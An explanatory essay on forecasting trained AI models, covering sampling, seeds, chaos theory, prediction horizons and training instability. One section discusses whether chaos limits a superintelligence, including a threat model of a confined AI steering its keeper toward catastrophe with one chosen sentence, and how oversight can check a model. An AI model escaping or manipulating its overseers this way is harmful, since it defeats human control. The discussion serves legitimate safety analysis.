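# Chaos, ignorance and the forecasting of trained AI models

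## What is there to forecast about a trained model?

Forecasting a trained AI model means stating in advance what it will do, such as which answer it will give to a question, how often it will make a certain mistake, or whether it will behave after release as it did in testing. The models are mostly large language models, the programs that produce text in chat assistants. Developers set up a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and the model's behaviour follows from those numbers instead of being written line by line. A finished model can therefore surprise the people who made it. Some surprises come from ignorance, because the forecaster lacks a fact or has not worked out what the known facts imply. Others come from chaos, in which a difference too small to measure at the start grows until it changes the result. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a model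 arrives at an answer and what a forecast of it could be about.

### From a prompt to an answer

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 lines of small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for a random integer between 1 and 30, with the instruction to reply with only the number. Ansari also made the same request for other ranges.

Those numbers are the weights, and training sets them. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage, and a quantity called the loss measures how little probability went to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear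 Dynamical Systems*, treats this as the repetition of one rule:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(old weights)

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the training text, so training already involves chance. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. After that the weights stay fixed, even when the model answers questions.

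When the prompt arrives, the computer carries out a forward pass. A list of numbers stands for each token, and each layer of the network adds a correction to every list, calculated from that list and from the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer (models have between 6 and about 100 of them) comes a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

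pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Lowering it shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores, and at zero the model always picks the top token. In Ansari's measurements of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the most likely integer accounted for 36% of the probability of a valid answer at temperature 1 and 58% at 0.7.

The steps so far involve no randomness, so the same weights and prompt give the same probabilities, apart from rounding error. The choice of a token looks random because the software makes it with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream of numbers without visible pattern. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method most serving software uses. The software draws a noise value for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit,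 and takes the token with the highest total. The same logits and seed therefore give the same choice. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass, repeating this until it chooses an end marker. This process is called generation, and one complete answer sampled this way is a rollout.

A rollout for the number prompt is only a few tokens long, short enough to calculate its probability by hand. If the tokeniser writes 17 as "1" followed by "7", then

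P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stop after "17")

Without the last factor, the probability of the answer 1 would include rollouts that answer 17, because those also begin with 1. Ansari added up these products for each integer, with and without a leading space, to get the probabilities of all thirty answers without sampling. As a check, Ansari also drew 5,000 samples from one model. The most common answer, 15, had a calculated probability of 57.9% and made up 58.7% of the samples.

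### Four forecasts

A forecast about this prompt could be one of four kinds. The first gives the exact output on one input, such as that the next reply will be 17. The second gives the probability of each possible output, in this case each of the thirty integers. The third, a rate forecast, states how often a behaviour will occur over many inputs, such as how many of the next million requests for a number, whatever range they mention, will produce a multiple of ten. The fourth, made while training is still under way, predicts what the training will produce.

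Even for a single prompt, how well the next reply can be forecast depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Google's gemma-3-4b returns 17 with probability 0.9996 when the experimenter has already written "Answer:" at the start of the reply, so anyone who has seen a few of its replies can forecast the next one. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, is much harder to forecast. Its most likely answer is 19, with probability 0.045, where an even spread would give 0.033, so a forecast of 19 would be wrong more than 95% of the time.

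Yet OLMo is easy to forecast in other respects. Ansari measured how far each model's probabilities are from an even spread using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the thirty absolute differences. For OLMo this distance is 0.063, so the probability of any group of integers is within 0.063 of what an even spread would give it. A forecaster who predicts that half of OLMo's valid replies to this prompt will be even numbers will therefore be off by at most about six percentage points in the long run, despite having almost no idea what the next reply will be.

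Gemma, so easy to forecast once tuned, looks quite different from the far side of its tuning. In the base model, 17 had slightly less than an even share of the probability. Qwen3-1.7B went the other way: its base version returned 17 more often than any other number, with probability 0.178, and its tuned version returns 15 with probability 0.993 and 17 hardly ever. Ansari compared 15 such pairs, and in all of them tuning made the answers less evenly spread. A forecast of that general effect would have been right every time, whereas the base models' answers gave no reliable hint of which number would win. (Ansari did not examine the tuning data. A forecaster who had it might have done better.)

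### What the predictor has to work with

How good a forecast can be depends on the predictor, the person or system making it, and on the information and computing power that predictor has. The best-equipped predictor has the weights, the prompt, the seed, a full description of the software and hardware, and enough computing power to run the same calculation as the server and read off the answer.

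Without the hardware details, a forecaster may not be able to reproduce a model's output exactly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order varies with the chip and with how many requests a server is handling at once. The effect is usually harmless. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second computer the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the seed, and found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They supplied the real preceding text for each token, so this figure overstates how well a whole answer can be forecast, since one mismatch can change everything after it. In an experiment from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a large Qwen model wrote 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, where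 the seed has no effect, and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace. When the experimenters fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The number prompt leaves little room for such drift, but rounding can cause a different kind of error. Ansari ran many of the models on two different machines. At temperature zero, the answers matched in 117 of 125 comparisons. In the other eight, the two leading integers were nearly tied and rounding differences changed which one the model chose, so the forecast was completely wrong.

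Without the seed, a predictor can't forecast the exact output, except for a model like the tuned gemma, but can still forecast the probability of each possible output. Computing these probabilities takes little compute for a short answer. Ansari needed at most 200 brief forward passes even for the range 1 to 100. A long answer has too many possibilities to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so even a predictor who has the weights must sample some rollouts and count the outcomes.

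Without the weights, a predictor can only count past outputs. Coronado-Blázquez (2025) did this in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asking two closed models, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for a random number 100 times per setting. A hundred replies are enough to identify a model that nearly always gives the same number, but too few for a model like OLMo. The estimate of a true share of 4.5% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, so it could easily be mistaken for the 3.3% expected if every number were equally likely. Past outputs are also a guide only to the prompts that produced them. Coronado-Blázquez found that just translating the request into another language changed the distribution of answers.

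A predictor who does not know the prompt can only make a rate forecast, though sometimes a strong one. For every range Ansari tried, the typical tuned model almost never returned the lowest or highest number allowed. The predictor can therefore say with some confidence that the reply will not be the maximum, even without knowing what the maximum is.

The weights are useful only to someone with enough computing power to run the model. Anyone else has to rely on counting samples that other people have generated.

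### Ignorance, chance and the seed

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. For a model whose weights are stored on a disk, lack of knowledge has to include lack of calculation, so epistemic unpredictability here means unpredictability that more knowledge or more computation would reduce.

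Whether the noise in the sampler counts as chance or as ignorance depends on the predictor as much as on the model. The noise is a fixed list of numbers to a predictor who has the seed. Otherwise it is chance, and knowing more about the weights does not help. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, without the seed, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the output of a strong generator from true randomness. The generators in ordinary serving software may not be that strong, and a determined observer might recover a seed from enough output.

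Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this sort of dependence. Two groups of data points may overlap when we measure one feature but separate once we measure a second, so what looked like chance was a missing measurement. Others see a deeper problem. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given "aleatoric" and "epistemic" too many meanings and should abandon the distinction. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. Young proposes asking instead which kind of information would reduce a given uncertainty. That question suits the seed well. A million recorded answers from OLMo would let us estimate its probabilities precisely but leave the next answer as uncertain as before. The seed,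 which may be a single number, would let anyone able to run the model work out that answer.

### A definition relative to the predictor

If predictability depends on the predictor, a definition should say so. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, published in January 2026, offer one. They define the unpredictability Q of an AI system as the smallest average penalty that any predictor within a given budget can achieve:

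Q = min over p̂ in F_b of the average of S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v )

V is the outcome of interest, and i, s and u are the input, the system and the user. The predictor assigns probabilities p̂ to the possible values of V, and the scoring rule S sets a penalty based on p̂ and the actual outcome v. The average penalty is lowest when p̂ matches the true probabilities. F_b is the family of predictors that can be trained and run within the budget b. Q need not reach zero, because some outcomes are uncertain even when their probabilities are known. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor that knows this still has an average penalty of 0.61 under the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

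Zhou and colleagues use V for validity, meaning whether the system's result is correct, or safe. They consider it a more practical target than the full behaviour, since a passenger wants to know whether a self-driving car will arrive and doesn't need to predict each turn of the wheel. However, validity is not always easier to forecast. They imagine a program that sends every customer complaint to the same department, which is the right one for 15% of complaints. Its output is trivial to forecast. A forecaster who predicts a mistake every time will be right in 85% of cases, but doing better requires working out where each complaint belongs, which is the task the program failed at.

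V in the formula can be the output itself, so the formula can be applied to the number prompt. By Ansari's figures, the lowest possible log-loss for a predictor who knows the probabilities but not the seed is about 3.37 for the base OLMo and 0.003 for the tuned gemma. If the predictor also has the seed and a budget large enough to run the model, both values fall to nearly zero.

The minimum in the definition conceals whether anyone has a reason to choose the best rule. A family that contains the rule "always say 17" makes gemma almost perfectly predictable, even if nobody has yet found a reason to pick that rule. Someone who has never seen a reply from either model and assigns equal probability to thirty numbers has a loss of 3.40 on both. For OLMo, nearly all of that loss comes from not knowing the seed, and studying the model would reduce it by 0.03. For gemma, nearly all of it comes from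 not knowing the model, and a handful of samples would remove most of it.

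## How does chaos differ from a predictor's ignorance?

A predictor who doesn't know a model's seed is missing one number, and learning it removes the uncertainty. Uncertainty about a chaotic system is much harder to remove, because a predictor may know the system's rule perfectly and its starting state almost perfectly, and still have no idea what state it will be in a short time later.

The logistic map, which biologists have used to model animal populations, is a simple example. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Next year's population is then

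next x = 4x(1 − x)

A population that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.840, 0.538 and 0.994 over the next three years. One that starts at 0.3001 goes to 0.840, 0.537 and 0.994, so the two are still nearly the same. By the twelfth year, the first is at 0.554 and the second at 0.147. The calculation involves no randomness, and anyone can repeat it on a pocket calculator.

### Sensitivity and the Lyapunov exponent

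Mathematicians call this behaviour sensitivity to initial conditions. In its weak form, it means that every starting state has others, as close to it as you like, whose paths eventually move at least some fixed distance away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), last revised in 2024, points out that this leaves open how fast the paths separate. Chaos researchers usually have a stronger form in mind, in which almost all neighbouring paths separate exponentially:

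distance after time t ≈ d × e^(Lt)

Here d is the starting distance and L is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby states separate. (L is not the training loss.) For a rule f that works in steps, each step multiplies a tiny error by the slope |f′(x)|, so L is the long-run average of ln|f′(x)|. The slope of the logistic map is |4 − 8x|, which on average doubles the error each step, so L = ln 2, or about 0.69. Twelve doublings turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.41, the gap between the two populations above.

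The match is a little lucky, because errors grow very unevenly. Near x = 0.5 the slope is close to zero and errors shrink. Both populations were near 0.46 in the eighth year, and by the ninth the gap between them had fallen from 0.028 to 0.009. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that philosophers, physicists and mathematicians have misread the exponent. It is an average over infinite time, so a positive value does not guarantee that errors will grow over any given finite period. Even standard chaotic systems have regions where errors shrink for a while.

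A positive exponent is not enough for chaos either. If a rule multiplies x by 1.1 at every step, errors grow exponentially, but so does x, and a forecast that starts 1% off stays 1% off. The logistic map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 and then folds it back onto itself, so errors grow while the values stay within the same limits. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of chaos, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists counterexamples to all the leading candidates. In practice, the usual sign of chaos is a positive exponent in a bounded system.

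### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of a. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the growing error reaches that size:

d × e^(LT) = a, and therefore T = (1/L) ln(a/d)

T is the prediction horizon. It grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so measuring the initial state k times more accurately adds (ln k)/L to T, however accurate the measurement already was.

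Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through a physical case for the research group AI Impacts. Three discs stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disc has a radius r of 2 cm, and the gap g between discs is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a disc along parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/r. The bounce doubles this angle, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/r to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least 2gd/r apart, which is 5d with Heninger's measurements.

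The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and L is at least ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply the error by at least 5¹², about 240 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits a disc in the centre, the other misses it. Heninger argues that nobody can do better than this even in principle, because by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact starting position would mean a less exact starting velocity.

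The table shows how many bounces a forecaster can predict to within 2 cm for each starting error. For comparison, the last column shows an imaginary case in which each bounce increases the error by the size of the starting error.

| Error at the start | Horizon if the error grows fivefold per bounce | Horizon if each bounce adds a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 bounces | 19 bounces |
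| 1 micrometre | 6.2 bounces | 20,000 bounces |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 bounces | 20 million bounces |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 11.9 bounces | 200 million bounces |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets a predictor forecast about four more bounces on the chaotic table, but about a thousand times as far ahead on the non-chaotic one.

How much this matters in practice depends on L. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle may well be chaotic, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts its Lyapunov time (1/L) at probably no less than 100,000 years, which is too long to matter when planning for the next century. For chaos in networks of nerve cells, the same source gives a typical Lyapunov time of under a second.

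### What extra knowledge is worth

Chaos is awkward to contrast with ignorance because it produces unpredictability only when the predictor is already ignorant of something. The underlying equations are deterministic, so a given state is always followed by the same sequence of states. If d is zero, the formula gives no error at any later time. One could fairly say that the pinball forecaster doesn't know the later decimal places of the ball's position, and that chaotic unpredictability is just epistemic unpredictability.

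I think the distinction still holds, but as a difference in how much a forecast improves with added knowledge. If a model almost always answers 17, a forecaster can learn nearly everything needed to predict it from a handful of sampled replies. On the pinball table, going from millimetre to atomic precision, a ten-million-fold improvement, lets the forecaster predict only ten more bounces.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chaos*, learning N bits about the future of a chaotic path takes at least N bits about its start. Each bounce on Heninger's table uses up at least 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 5), so twelve bounces use up about 28, and predicting the thirteenth takes more. By contrast, a 64-bit seed fixes a sampler's noise for millions of tokens, and a predictor who has the seed needs no more information about the noise.

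Werndl asked what kind of unpredictability chaotic systems have that other deterministic systems lack. Several popular answers fail. One is that errors eventually exceed any tolerance, however small they were at first, but this also happens under the non-chaotic rule that multiplies by 1.1. Another is that errors grow exponentially, but they do so under that rule too, and don't always do so over finite times in chaotic systems. A third is that a chaotic system reliably settles onto an attractor, a set of states that draws in paths from around it, but moves unpredictably on the attractor. However, many chaotic systems have no attractor, and some non-chaotic systems also behave this way.

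Werndl's own answer relies on mixing, the property of spreading any group of starting states through the whole space like ink in water. For any two events A and B, where A has some chance of happening,

P(B now, given A n steps ago) → P(B) as n grows

Information about the sufficiently distant past is practically useless for prediction. Suppose we measure the logistic population and find it between 0.300 and 0.301. We then know a good deal about the next few years. But the chance that the population is below 0.1 thirty years later is about 20%, the same as we would have estimated without the measurement.

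Mixing is a contested definition of chaos, and the encyclopedia lists some counterexamples to it. It also doesn't specify a timescale, since "sufficiently distant" could mean a second or a million years. For forecasting, the exponent gives a rough idea of how soon a forecast stops being useful, and mixing describes what the forecaster can still predict after that, the long-run frequency of each outcome.

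### Averages and paths

What remains predictable can be useful. For almost any starting value, a long run of the logistic map spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and half its time below 0.5. Two runs whose values differ every year will still produce nearly the same histogram, because an error in the starting state changes the order of the values but hardly affects how often each occurs.

We can predict a place's climate much further ahead than its weather. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that after about ten days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere is less accurate than a guess based on historical records for that place. We can use those records to estimate fairly well how many days it will rain next July, but not to predict whether it will rain on a given day.

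Weather forecasters now make daily predictions that fall between the exact path and the long-run average. They run the simulation many times, typically 50, from almost identical starting states, and report the share of runs in which it rains. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that the spread of the runs also indicates how predictable the atmosphere is at that moment, because the horizon varies with the starting state. Relief agencies use these probabilities to send supplies before a storm arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the unpredictability of chaotic systems a myth, which seems too strong for pinball but is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes forecasting pointless.

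Heninger and Johnson list two ways that forecasts of averages can also fail. In a non-stationary system, the frequencies drift unpredictably. A multistable system can settle into more than one kind of behaviour, depending on the basin (the set of starting points leading to a given attractor) in which it began, so a forecaster has to know the basin before giving an average. In the worst case, the basins are riddled, meaning that every starting point in one basin has points of another arbitrarily close to it.

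Predicting an average depends more on knowing the rule than on knowing the starting state. Changing the 4 in the logistic map to 3.6785, another value at which it is chaotic, makes the population settle between about 0.27 and 0.92. It then never falls below 0.1, whereas with 4 it is below that level 20% of the time. So a forecaster who cares about rates should usually put effort into learning the rule, where more knowledge can still help a lot, and much less into the last decimal places of the starting state.

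### When better measurement stops paying at all

In the horizon formula, T grows slowly as d shrinks but has no upper limit, so a forecaster with a good enough measurement can in principle predict as far ahead as they like. This is true of the model that made chaos famous, three equations for a convecting fluid that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Palmer argues that it is probably not true of the weather, and that Lorenz said so in a less famous 1969 paper.

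The argument turns on size. Errors in the position of a large storm system double in about three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the cloud faster still. Now imagine a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the boxes removes the error at the old smallest scale but leaves errors at the new one, and if those grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half as much time as the original seven days. The next halving adds a quarter as much:

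7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

However many times the forecaster halves the error, the forecast cannot extend beyond two weeks. In the horizon formula, L is no longer a constant but rises as the errors get smaller, quickly enough to cancel the gain from measuring better. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect. It applies to any error greater than zero, however small.

Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether this limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. The question is related to the Millennium Prize problem of whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

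Palmer also describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig showing that a network trained to imitate a chaotic system need not be chaotic itself. They made pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, once with physics-based models and once with Pangu, a neural network trained on weather data. When they cut the starting difference to a thousandth of its usual size, it grew rapidly in the physics-based models, as the theory predicts, but hardly grew in Pangu. Pangu had learned to forecast the weather about as well as the physics-based models without acquiring the weather's sensitivity to tiny disturbances, presumably because its training data contained no examples of errors that small.

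### Predicting with an exact copy

No one can forecast the atmosphere with exactly zero error. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and every force, and could therefore know the entire future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* argues that no intelligence inside a world like ours, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict the actual future. Measuring the starting state perfectly would also require recording infinitely many digits.

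A trained network is much smaller than the universe, and a predictor can know its state exactly, as Laplace imagined for the universe. Its weights are a finite list of numbers with finitely many digits, so a computer can copy them without error. The prompt and the seed are also finite. If a predictor has all of these and performs the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, d is zero and stays zero, whatever the value of L. Chaos therefore cannot make a stored network unpredictable to a predictor with an exact copy.

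I find this argument sound, and the experiment by Thinking Machines, in which 1,000 long answers came out identical once the order of the additions was fixed, is about as direct a confirmation as one could ask for. It proves less than it may seem to, though. Sensitivity belongs to the network, while unpredictability also depends on the predictor, and the argument removes the second without touching the first. Two computers running the logistic map from 0.3 with the same rounding will agree for ever, and the map is as chaotic as before. If one of them has the sixteenth decimal place wrong, they part company after about fifty steps. In a digital system, then, extra knowledge pays poorly right up to the last digit, and that digit pays for everything. (The copy also has to do all the work of the original to get the answer. Whether any shortcut exists is a separate matter, that of computational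 irreducibility.)

A physical version of the argument fails. According to AI Impacts, where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

Most people who want to forecast a model cannot meet every condition for an exact copy, so error enters their calculation. Different hardware is the closest parallel to the pinball table, because it rounds numbers differently and so introduces tiny errors at many points. Whether those errors grow or die out depends on how sensitive the network is. A predictor who runs a compressed version of the model to save money has a related problem, but there the error is in the rule as well as the state.

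Unknown inputs are mostly a problem of ignorance. Before a model's release, its developer doesn't have users' questions, which makes it hard to predict what the model will tell them. Chaos becomes relevant only when the developer knows roughly what a user will ask and the exact wording affects the answer.

These difficulties combine when a model interacts with the outside world. If a network plays pinball through a camera, a predictor with an exact copy of the network can work out which flipper it will press in response to any given image, but the next image depends on the ball, whose exact state nobody knows. Similarly, when a model searches the web or holds a long conversation, the predictor has to forecast the rest of the system as well as the network, including people, some of whose behaviour may be chaotic.

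### Does chaos limit what an intelligence can do?

Heninger's pinball argument is part of a 2023 AI Impacts investigation that set out to show that chaos limits the abilities of any intelligence, even one with unlimited computing power. Heninger and Johnson reason that planning requires prediction, and that prediction in a chaotic system brings only logarithmic returns, so additional intelligence soon stops helping. AI Impacts compares pinball with two other games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Machines have overtaken people at chess, where there was plenty of room to improve. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. If the argument is right, we can dismiss stories in which a confined AI sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe by saying one carefully chosen sentence to its keeper.

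Critics accepted the geometry but rejected the conclusion, because the calculation is about a ball that nobody touches after the launch and so cannot show how well a player could do. Heninger concedes near the end of the piece that professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper, and avoid the discs as much as they can. Controlling the ball this way lets them score highly without being able to predict a dozen bounces.

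Chaos that can't be avoided may still be controllable, and the horizon formula can be used to work out how much control is needed. Suppose a machine can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course with the same accuracy after every third bounce. In three bounces the error grows, at Heninger's rate, by a factor of 125, to 1.25 cm. That is still within the 2 cm tolerance, and the next nudge resets it. The machine could keep the ball on its chosen path indefinitely without ever forecasting more than three bounces ahead. Engineers use the same principle to hold turbulent plasma in place in experimental fusion reactors, with controllers that are fast but not especially sophisticated. Sensitivity even makes control easier, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

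Another objection is that the argument would apply equally to people, who also plan among chaotic systems and have done rather well. To conclude that chaos puts a low ceiling on what machines can do, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. AI Impacts does not claim this. It says that many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and it doubts that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

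I think the critics are right about the general claim about ability, since a limit on forecasting one path of one system is not a limit on getting results. But their reply relies on control, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says that a controller must be able to act on the system in the same way as the disturbances do, and faster than the Lyapunov time. Anyone who wanted to steer the weather, for example, would have to adjust the inputs every day. Control therefore doesn't help a plan that consists of one push followed by a long wait, as in the story of the single well-chosen sentence.

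It is much less clear whether people are hard to steer for the same reason. AI Impacts found evidence of both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale from single nerve cells to societies, but could not establish that atomic disturbances regularly grow large enough to change what a person does. Critics add that people routinely manipulate one another without forecasting anyone's brain activity.

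The operator of an AI model can use both of the pinball player's methods, by keeping the model to tasks where its behaviour is steady and by checking its work every few steps. These methods aren't available to someone who has to predict in March what the model will do in June and will have no access to it in between.

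## Can the result of training be predicted?

A developer chooses the data, the network and the step size, and an exact repeat of a training run produces an identical model. Forecasting would be easy if a slightly different run gave a slightly different model, but training may amplify small differences.

### When two runs move apart

Imagine two runs of gradient descent that use the same data but start a tiny distance d apart in one weight. If h is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes, then the slopes at the two starting points differ by about h × d. Each step subtracts the step size η times the slope, so after one step,

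new gap = d − ηhd = (1 − ηh) × d

With a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the gap between two nearby runs at each step. A curvature of −1, as near the top of a hill, makes the gap 1.1 times as large, so a hundred such steps multiply it by nearly 14,000. A curvature of 25 multiplies the gap by −1.5, because both runs overshoot the bottom of the valley and land on the other side, further apart than before. Nearby runs approach each other when the curvature is between 0 and 2/η (here 20) and separate when it is outside that range.

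A real network's weights can move in many directions, each with its own curvature, which changes during training. The Lyapunov exponent of training is the average growth rate of the gap between two runs. Exceeding the 2/η limit does not always ruin a run. Farid trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the run stayed stable even though several directions had curvatures 5% to 14% above the limit. Along the path the weights took, the curvature was equal to 2/η. We can use the formula to calculate when two runs start to separate, but we need experiments to find out how different the finished models will be.

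### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that four sources of randomness in training had almost the same effect on the result. The conventional view had been that runs differ mainly because they start from different random weights. They trained a 14-layer network to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Each set of 100 runs varied only one thing: the starting weights, the order of the images, the random cropping and flipping of the images, or the rounding in the graphics-card software. Across the four sets, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points around an average near 90%, and a typical pair of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images.

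Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would do this. They moved a single weight to the next number a 32-bit computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else the same. After one pass through the training images, which takes about 100 steps, the accuracy of the original and altered networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three passes, it differed by 10.42 points. Both networks again finished with about 90% accuracy, but over 100 such runs, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, about as often as networks that had started from completely different weights. A small language model showed the same pattern.

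This explains why the four sources matched. Each changes some weight by at least one bit, so each produces at least this much variation.

Linear models, which have no hidden layers, were the exception. Their loss has no negative curvature, so with a suitable step size, small differences between runs do not grow, and one-bit changes did not alter any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

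### The Butterfly Effect experiments

Summers and Dinneen changed the bit before the first step of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing and size of a change matter. They trained a 20-layer network on the same photographs, usually for 20,000 to 25,000 steps. At a chosen step they copied the network, nudged the copy's weights, and trained both versions to the end on the same images in the same order. Without a nudge the two versions ended up identical, so any difference was due to the nudge.

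They nudged the weights either in the direction of an extra training step on a different batch of images or in a random direction. The nudges ranged from 0.01% to more than 10% of the size of the network's starting weights. To make even smaller nudges, they changed only some of the weights, down to a single weight.

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because different weights can do the same job. Kwok and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the loss barrier. To find it, one mixes the weights of networks A and B in various proportions and measures how much worse the mixtures perform than the originals:

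barrier = max over α of [ loss(αA + (1 − α)B) − α loss(A) − (1 − α) loss(B) ]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. If A and B lie in the same valley of the loss, the mixtures work about as well as the originals and the barrier is close to zero. If a ridge separates them, the barrier is high. A ridge can also separate two networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues measured the barrier again after rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's. They also compared how the two networks represented the same 1,000 images in their last block of layers.

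Nudging the network before the first step reliably led to a high barrier. Changing a single weight was enough, and that change was well below the noise that ordinary hardware introduces. Rearranging the neurons did not lower the barriers, and the networks' representations of the images differed too, so the runs had probably learned different functions. (A better rearrangement might still exist, as Kwok and colleagues concede.)

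This sensitivity faded quickly. The same nudges produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000). Halfway through, only very large nudges, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were runs that raised the step size more gradually at the start, but combining the two did not remove the sensitivity at the very beginning. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether larger batches help.

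Despite the name "butterfly effect", the measurements don't match ordinary chaos, which would make the gap grow exponentially and in proportion to the nudge. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the size of the nudge made almost no difference to the curves. The prediction-horizon formula that works for pinball therefore can't be applied to training.

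The result from Kwok and colleagues also seems to conflict with the earlier study by Summers and Dinneen, who trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, introduced randomness only after that, and still found nearly the full variation in accuracy. Part of the explanation is that Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness on until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues gave one nudge and then left the two runs alone. The studies also used different measures. Two networks in the same valley have no barrier between them but can still give different answers to individual questions. Both findings can be right if the early steps determine which valley a run ends in and later randomness determines where in the valley it stops.

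Most developers fine-tune an already trained network on a new task. For image networks, longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable, and small nudges produced barriers close to zero. Longer pre-training did not consistently have this effect in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT, a language model from 2018, from three stages of its pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily trained version was the least stable. They saw signs of the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

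### Riddled basins

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) proposes a reason why such tiny changes can matter. The basins of training may be riddled, with starting weights that lead to different outcomes mixed together at every scale.

They worked this out in a network with four weights. It has two hidden neurons, each with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and it computes

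f(x) = ½ [ b₁ tanh(√2 a₁x) + b₂ tanh(√2 a₂x) ]

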